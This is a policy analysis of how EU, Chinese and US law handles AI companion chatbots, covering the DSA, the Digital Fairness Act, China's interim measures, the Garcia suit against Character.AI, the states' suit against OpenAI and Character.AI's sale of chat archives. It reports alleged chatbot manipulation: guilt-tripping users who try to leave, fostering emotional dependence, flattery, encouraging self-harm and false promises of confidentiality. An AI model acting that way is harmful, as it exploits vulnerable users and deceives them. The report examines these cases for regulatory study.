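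The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these services must assess the risks they create, including risks to elections, children and mental wellbeing. They must also reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties work well for feeds, because a company can count how many people saw a post and change the ranking. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that a short-video platform's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the DSA, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Anyone who opens the app can see these features, but an inspector would have to look at conversations to find the equivalent in an AI companion.

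On 31 August 2026 the Commission nevertheless brought one chatbot under the strictest rules by designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. PPC Land reported in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about 3.5 times the threshold. The decision brought the number of designated services to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The law firm says that ChatGPT must comply by January 2027, while PPC Land gives the end of December 2026. The duties had therefore not yet taken effect in early December.

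It is unclear whether classifying ChatGPT as a search engine covers only searches, such as questions about tonight's news, or also personal conversations, such as those about a divorce. A narrow reading would limit the risk assessment to matters such as slanted answers about candidates. A broad reading would also require OpenAI to assess emotional dependence and allow researchers to apply for data on it. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission to answer many of the questions the decision raises through its supervision over the coming months.

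Even a broad reading of the DSA would leave gaps. The DSA's own ban on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes, so it does not cover ChatGPT as a search engine. The strictest rules also apply only above a user threshold. A companion app that two million Europeans talked to every night would be exempt from them, even though each user might be more exposed to its influence than a typical ChatGPT user.

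### Two European proposals from autumn 2026

EU consumer law requires less proof than the AI Act because nobody has to show significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already forbids misleading and aggressive selling that is likely to lead people into transactions they would not otherwise have made. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the directive, properly interpreted, already outlaws interfaces that use data and behavioural weaknesses to keep people online. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, agrees in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing law often covers deceptive design but says this has not stopped it from spreading. She blames the complicated legal assessments regulators must make before they can call a practice unfair.

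The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its Article 10 would forbid any trader from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could enforce some of the rules itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

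The lonely subscriber would have a better case under this law. An authority would have to show that the companion was likely to manipulate people like him, but it would not have to show that €390 was a significant loss. A company might argue that a chatbot's sentences are not part of its "interface", and that question would need a ruling.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act could also cover how a companion responds when a user says goodbye. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the draft makes clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. A companion that guilt-trips a user into staying could therefore break the law even if the user spends no money. The proposal also lists ten deceptive practices that would always be illegal, including fake notifications and repeated attempts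 to make people reverse a decision. That list might cover a companion that pleaded after every goodbye, though probably not a single "You're leaving already?"

The proposal is less helpful on loneliness itself. Sibony and colleagues note that it allows for people being made vulnerable by their circumstances as well as by age or disability. But according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the circumstances must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Ordinary loneliness might not meet that standard, though a recent bereavement might. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the law should take more account of temporary states such as exhaustion, distress and loneliness, because companies can infer them from behaviour and adapt to them.

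The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, but the proposal would ban only personalised advertising that profiles minors or uses sensitive data, such as health information. A companion might break that rule if it timed an advertisement to a user's mention of depression, but might not if it timed one to his having no plans for Christmas.

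Companies would mainly have to provide an off switch for addictive features, including certain AI interactions. Eastmoney, citing a leaked draft, reported that this would cover AI that simulates a relationship to prolong use. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves through a series of tedious choices. The X trial gives this worry some support, since most participants were on the default feed beforehand. An off switch also makes more sense for autoplay than for a companion, because a video app still has videos without autoplay, while a companion that stops simulating a relationship is no longer the product its user came for.

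The other proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, is stricter but protects only minors. Companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". According to Roeingh, the same duty would apply to general conversational chatbots, which removes the doubt about whether products such as ChatGPT are covered. Roeingh also asks how a company can test for harm that may take a long time to appear. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, most of the rise in users' distress about losing their chatbot came in the last of four weeks, so a test lasting one afternoon would have missed it.

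The two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the Digital Fairness Act, and its rules would start to apply a year after it entered into force. Eastmoney reports that the German government objected in October, arguing that the Commission should amend the existing directive instead. The Commission expects the act to save consumers €13.7 billion a year and cost companies €678 million. The savings include the value of lost time, so they depend heavily on how one values time that users partly enjoyed.

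The Digital Fairness Act would cover only dealings between businesses and consumers. It would apply to an AI companion that recommended a sponsor's course, but probably not to one that recommended a political candidate, unless the recommendation also affected what the user bought or how long they kept using the companion.

### China's measures on human-like services

China regulates companion-style AI as a separate category of service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government agencies published interim measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The measures cover AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and offers the public in China continuous emotional interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation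 of the final text by the law firm City-Yuwa. The Cyberspace Administration's consultation draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), did not include the word "continuous". Adding it should help to exclude AI whose emotional interaction is only brief, such as a customer-service bot that apologises for a late parcel.

The measures are meant to encourage these products as well as restrain them. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists healthy development among the measures' aims, along with national security and the protection of individuals. 董 and 汪 (2026) note in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese journal article on the measures, that a 2025 national policy called for faster development of companion applications.

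The table shows the main duties in the December 2025 draft. The final measures take the same general approach, but details such as thresholds may differ.

| Subject | What the draft required of companies |
|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene if they show extreme emotion or addiction. Suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Do not design a service to replace social contact or create dependence. |
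| Manipulation | Do not use algorithms, misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. |
| Leaving | Provide an easy way out, and do not obstruct users who want to stop. |
| Minors | Get a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and offer a special mode with time limits and controls for guardians. |
| Crises | Have a human take over if a user states an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, and contact a guardian or emergency contact. |
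| Security assessment | Carry one out at launch, after major changes, and on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. |

Several of these duties address behaviour that researchers have observed. The rule on leaving would forbid a character from restraining a user who says goodbye, and would probably forbid many milder pleas too. But the draft applied only to services for the public in mainland China, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The rule would therefore not have protected foreign users of Talkie, which belongs to the Chinese company MiniMax and was one of the two worst apps in De Freitas's audit of farewells.

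The threshold for a security assessment, 100,000 monthly users, is also far below the 45 million at which the DSA's strictest duties begin, although the two laws count users in different markets. A separate set of Chinese rules from spring 2026 requires expert ethics reviews for certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, according to Latham & Watkins. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), treats these reviews as the foundation of a layered system covering chatbots, virtual humans and robots.

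### Proving an effect or supervising a service

In the same lonely subscriber's case, a Chinese regulator applying rules like the draft's could check whether the company had carried out its security assessment, what it had done to detect dependence, and whether users could leave easily. The regulator could find a breach of any of these requirements without knowing why the man bought the course or whether he could afford it. A European authority applying the AI Act, by contrast, has to show how the companion affected people's decisions and what harm followed, often after the harm has occurred.

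Companies complain that terms such as "significant harm" and "appreciably impair" make it hard to know what the law allows. Vague terms also weaken enforcement, because a cautious authority will avoid cases it could lose. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends reversing the burden of proof, so that traders would have to show that their designs do not exploit consumers' vulnerability. This would put the burden on the party that has the prompts and chat logs and can run tests. But companies would have to prove a negative, which is expensive for a small firm, and they would all have a reason to study their users' weaknesses in detail.

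Supervising a service still involves vague terms. An "emotional trap" is no easier to define than a manipulative technique, and someone has to decide which purchases are unreasonable. 董 and 汪 criticise the final Chinese measures for defining terms imprecisely, leaving the position of the regulated companies unclear, and using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They want users' mental state to count as well. They also propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and worry that companies may comply formally without adapting their safeguards to the risks.

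A more serious objection to the Chinese approach is that a company can't assess a user's emotions and dependence without monitoring private conversations. The draft required companies to protect privacy while doing so, but they would still have to analyse very personal messages for signs of despair or addiction. They would also make mistakes. If 2% of a service's million users were dependent, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag 18,000 people correctly and 49,000 wrongly. Nearly three out of four people flagged would not be dependent. A pop-up suggesting a break would do them little harm, but a call to a relative could reveal something the user had told only the chatbot.

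This is more worrying because the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, is one of the five agencies behind the measures, and national security is among the measures' stated purposes. Records of who is lonely or angry, and what people are attached to, would be useful to a government that wanted to watch its critics. Some of the duties avoid this danger because inspectors can check them without reading users' messages. For example, an inspector can open an app and say goodbye to test whether it lets people leave.

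China's rules also do not treat political persuasion as wrong in itself. The draft required companies to use training data consistent with "core socialist values" and banned content that endangers national security. A companion might well meet both requirements while praising government policy for months, even though it could break them by arguing for the policy's opponents in its first conversation.

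## Lawsuits and free-speech limits in the United States

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would make some of the European and Chinese rules hard to copy in the United States. How hard depends partly on whether the text a chatbot writes counts as speech. A federal court in Florida considered this in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing power and later licensed its model.

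### What Megan Garcia alleged

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's account while ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. A judge has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling contains no findings about what happened.

According to Garcia, her son began using Character.AI in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. The character asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest. He spent more time alone and quit his basketball team. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it a few days later and told the character he could come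 home to it right away. It asked him to do so, and he took his own life moments later.

His parents had sent him to a therapist who, by Garcia's account, did not know about the app and thought social media was causing his problems. But the messages don't show how much the companion contributed. In an earlier exchange, the boy had promised the same character that he would keep living.

### A defective product or harmful words

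Garcia argued that Character.AI was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a dangerous defect even if it was not careless. But courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. One court had rejected such a claim from a mother who blamed a video game for her son's stabbing. A Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, though, because the injured man blamed its distracting design rather than any idea it expressed.

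Conway divided Garcia's claims in the same way, allowing product liability claims over defects in the app but not over the "ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or a way to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and saying "uhm". Conway also let Garcia pursue claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, as well as claims against Google as a supplier.

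An age check is plainly part of an app's design, but a chatbot's stutter exists only in the words it writes, so it could also count as speech. Kirk and colleagues' experiment gives some support to treating a chatbot's manner as design, since they could adjust its warmth without choosing any particular message. But adjusting the warmth still changed the chatbot's words, and a company could compare that warmth to a novelist's tone. Much of a companion's possible influence lies in traits like these, whose legal status is disputed.

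### Whether a chatbot's text is speech

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, but said it also had to show that the characters' output was speech. The company compared the output to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but didn't explain why words assembled by a language model express anything. "At this stage", Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

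Conway relied on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. An algorithm that a platform writes to remove posts supporting a certain position carries out a human decision about what to express. Barrett questioned whether any human has made such a decision when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second situation.

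Garcia's lawyers went further, arguing that the First Amendment does not protect predictive text at all and would not protect output this harmful even if it were speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

The free-speech group FIRE supported an appeal, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the question of whether chatbot text counts as speech has profound implications because people use AI to communicate, find information and create knowledge. A reader can learn from a paragraph whether or not its author meant anything by it. And if no chatbot's text counted as speech, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticise it without violating the First Amendment. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company's request for dismissal also cited a long series of cases in which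 courts threw out claims that media had caused a suicide or killing.

The ruling was narrower than critics sometimes suggest. Conway did not decide that chatbot text is unprotected, and in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman points to the words "at this stage" in her ruling. A trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, and the defendants had no automatic right to appeal it immediately.

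They never got a final answer, because in January 2026 Garcia settled with all the remaining defendants, who also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

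### What this means for laws on persuasion

If a chatbot's text is speech, a state law banning AI companions from urging users to vote for a candidate would restrict that speech because of its subject. Courts rarely uphold such laws. The state would have to prove that it had a compelling reason and that no narrower rule would work. Political advocacy is also the kind of speech that American courts protect most strongly. The small effect in the universal basic income experiment would make the state's case even harder to prove.

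A rule that lets users turn off a companion's memory, or limits how often it can send notifications, has a much better chance in court because it applies whatever the companion says about politics. A company could still challenge rules of this kind. Age checks, for example, can discourage adults from reading lawful material, and a compulsory notice makes a company say something it might prefer not to say.

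Under Barrett's distinction, a company that instructs its chatbot to support a candidate has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than one whose chatbot picked up the same bias in training, because the instruction reflects a human decision to express a view. A system prompt containing that instruction could help prove manipulation in Europe, but in the United States the company might use it to prove that the chatbot's words were the company's own political speech.

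Hidden selling is easier to regulate because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A state could probably require a companion to disclose that a sponsor had paid for a recommendation. Requiring it to disclose that it had been instructed to promote a political view would be legally riskier, but less risky than banning the persuasion itself. Orchinik and Rand's experiments suggest that warnings can reduce a chatbot's influence on political opinions.

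### Immunity for other people's posts

Social media companies have a second defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie on Facebook, the victim can usually sue the user but not Meta.

This immunity probably does not cover text that a chatbot writes itself. The statute does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information, and the company's own model composes the replies. A company could argue that the model responds to the user's prompts and learned from other people's writing. That argument is stronger when the chatbot quotes a web page than when it tells a user that it misses him.

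Character.AI is a harder case because users write the descriptions of many characters. The company might have immunity for a description that a user published. But Garcia alleged that even these characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data, which would make the company partly responsible for their replies. Her case did not settle the immunity question because the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app was not a product.

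The two defences are also hard to combine. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own speech has to accept that it helped to create them, which weakens any claim that someone else provided them. In Garcia's case, the company avoided part of this problem by invoking its users' right to listen. Goldman found this puzzling because it left the company's own role under the First Amendment unclear.

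### What lawsuits reveal about private conversations

A lawsuit can uncover conversations that outsiders would not otherwise see, because each side can demand relevant records from the other. Those records can still be kept from the public. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, Garcia said her lawsuit had revealed more messages that her son wrote in the minutes before he died. Her lawyers had read them, but she could not, because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

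The transcripts that emerge are a highly selective sample. Usually someone has died or suffered serious harm, a relative has found the chats, and a lawyer has thought the case worth bringing. Suppose an app has 10 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people, would die by suicide in a given year without it. There would be 1,100 deaths if the app raised the risk by a tenth and 900 if it lowered the risk by a tenth. In either case, many of those who died would have used the app shortly beforehand, and lawyers could find disturbing conversations in some of their chats.

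Lawsuits over alleged harm leave out people whom companion apps may have helped. Browning cites a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, which credits companions with benefits including fewer suicidal thoughts. The students' accounts don't prove that the app helped.

Lawsuits are even less informative about political persuasion. If an AI companion changed someone's vote, that person would have little to sue over and might never suspect the companion. Lawyers can also demand a company's internal experiments, which could show how strongly its chatbot influences people. But a settlement usually ends the search for evidence, and what the lawyers have found may stay confidential.

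### Eight states and a federal inquiry

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

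No court has yet tested these allegations. The experiments on flattery and warmth make some of them plausible, but cannot show why OpenAI designed ChatGPT as it did or how ChatGPT affected any particular user.

The states are suing under consumer protection law, which partly avoids the free-speech problem. They accuse OpenAI of misleading customers about ChatGPT's safety. A court can judge that accusation by comparing the company's public statements with what it knew, without deciding whether ChatGPT's own words are speech. The complaint that ChatGPT is excessively agreeable is more vulnerable to a free-speech defense, because ChatGPT expresses agreement in words. If the states win, they could obtain penalties, damages and court orders to change the product.

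States have used this approach against social media. The eight states sued OpenAI after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Their coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, but OpenAI faces other cases. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits and earlier suits by Florida and the Canadian province of British Columbia.

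The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is still at the investigation stage. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information about possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas do not mean that either company broke the law.

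An agency with subpoena power could in principle ask how a chatbot affects all its users. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Incident records would have much the same bias as lawsuits, because both start from cases where something visibly went wrong.

### Intimate records in a bankruptcy sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, including an archive of private conversations, some of which had lasted for months. The company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

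Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up the day before Character Technologies selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a judge made Character Technologies reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder. The deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from users, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

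The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. No court has confirmed their description of the archive, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises. They say the archive covers more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, links each chat to the user's profile, and contains risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. They also pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

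*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when consumer groups tested a chatbot that posed as a therapist, it promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". The chatbot's owner evidently had no plan to keep those conversations private.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It will get the brand, the apps, the AI models and adult users' accounts and chats. Character Technologies denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, on the grounds that the new owner plans to keep the service running and users will keep their characters and chat histories. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. As of 5 December,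 the sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

Minors' accounts and data will not go to the buyer, which meets part of the objection from the attorneys general. But the sale could still include data from children who registered as adults. Garcia told the Senate that the company also trained its models on children's conversations. If so, excluding the accounts would not remove what the models learned from those conversations. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models.

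Excluding minors, the archive covers about 19 million US accounts, so the buyer is paying roughly $1.70 for each, with the rest of the business included in the price. Chen and colleagues paid at least $2.39 to get one stranger to have one conversation with a chatbot. Many of the accounts are probably dormant, and Smirks and Pangs has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. But a buyer with a political or commercial aim would get existing relationships and a record of what each user had confided. It could change the characters' instructions while keeping their names and memories, and users might not notice.
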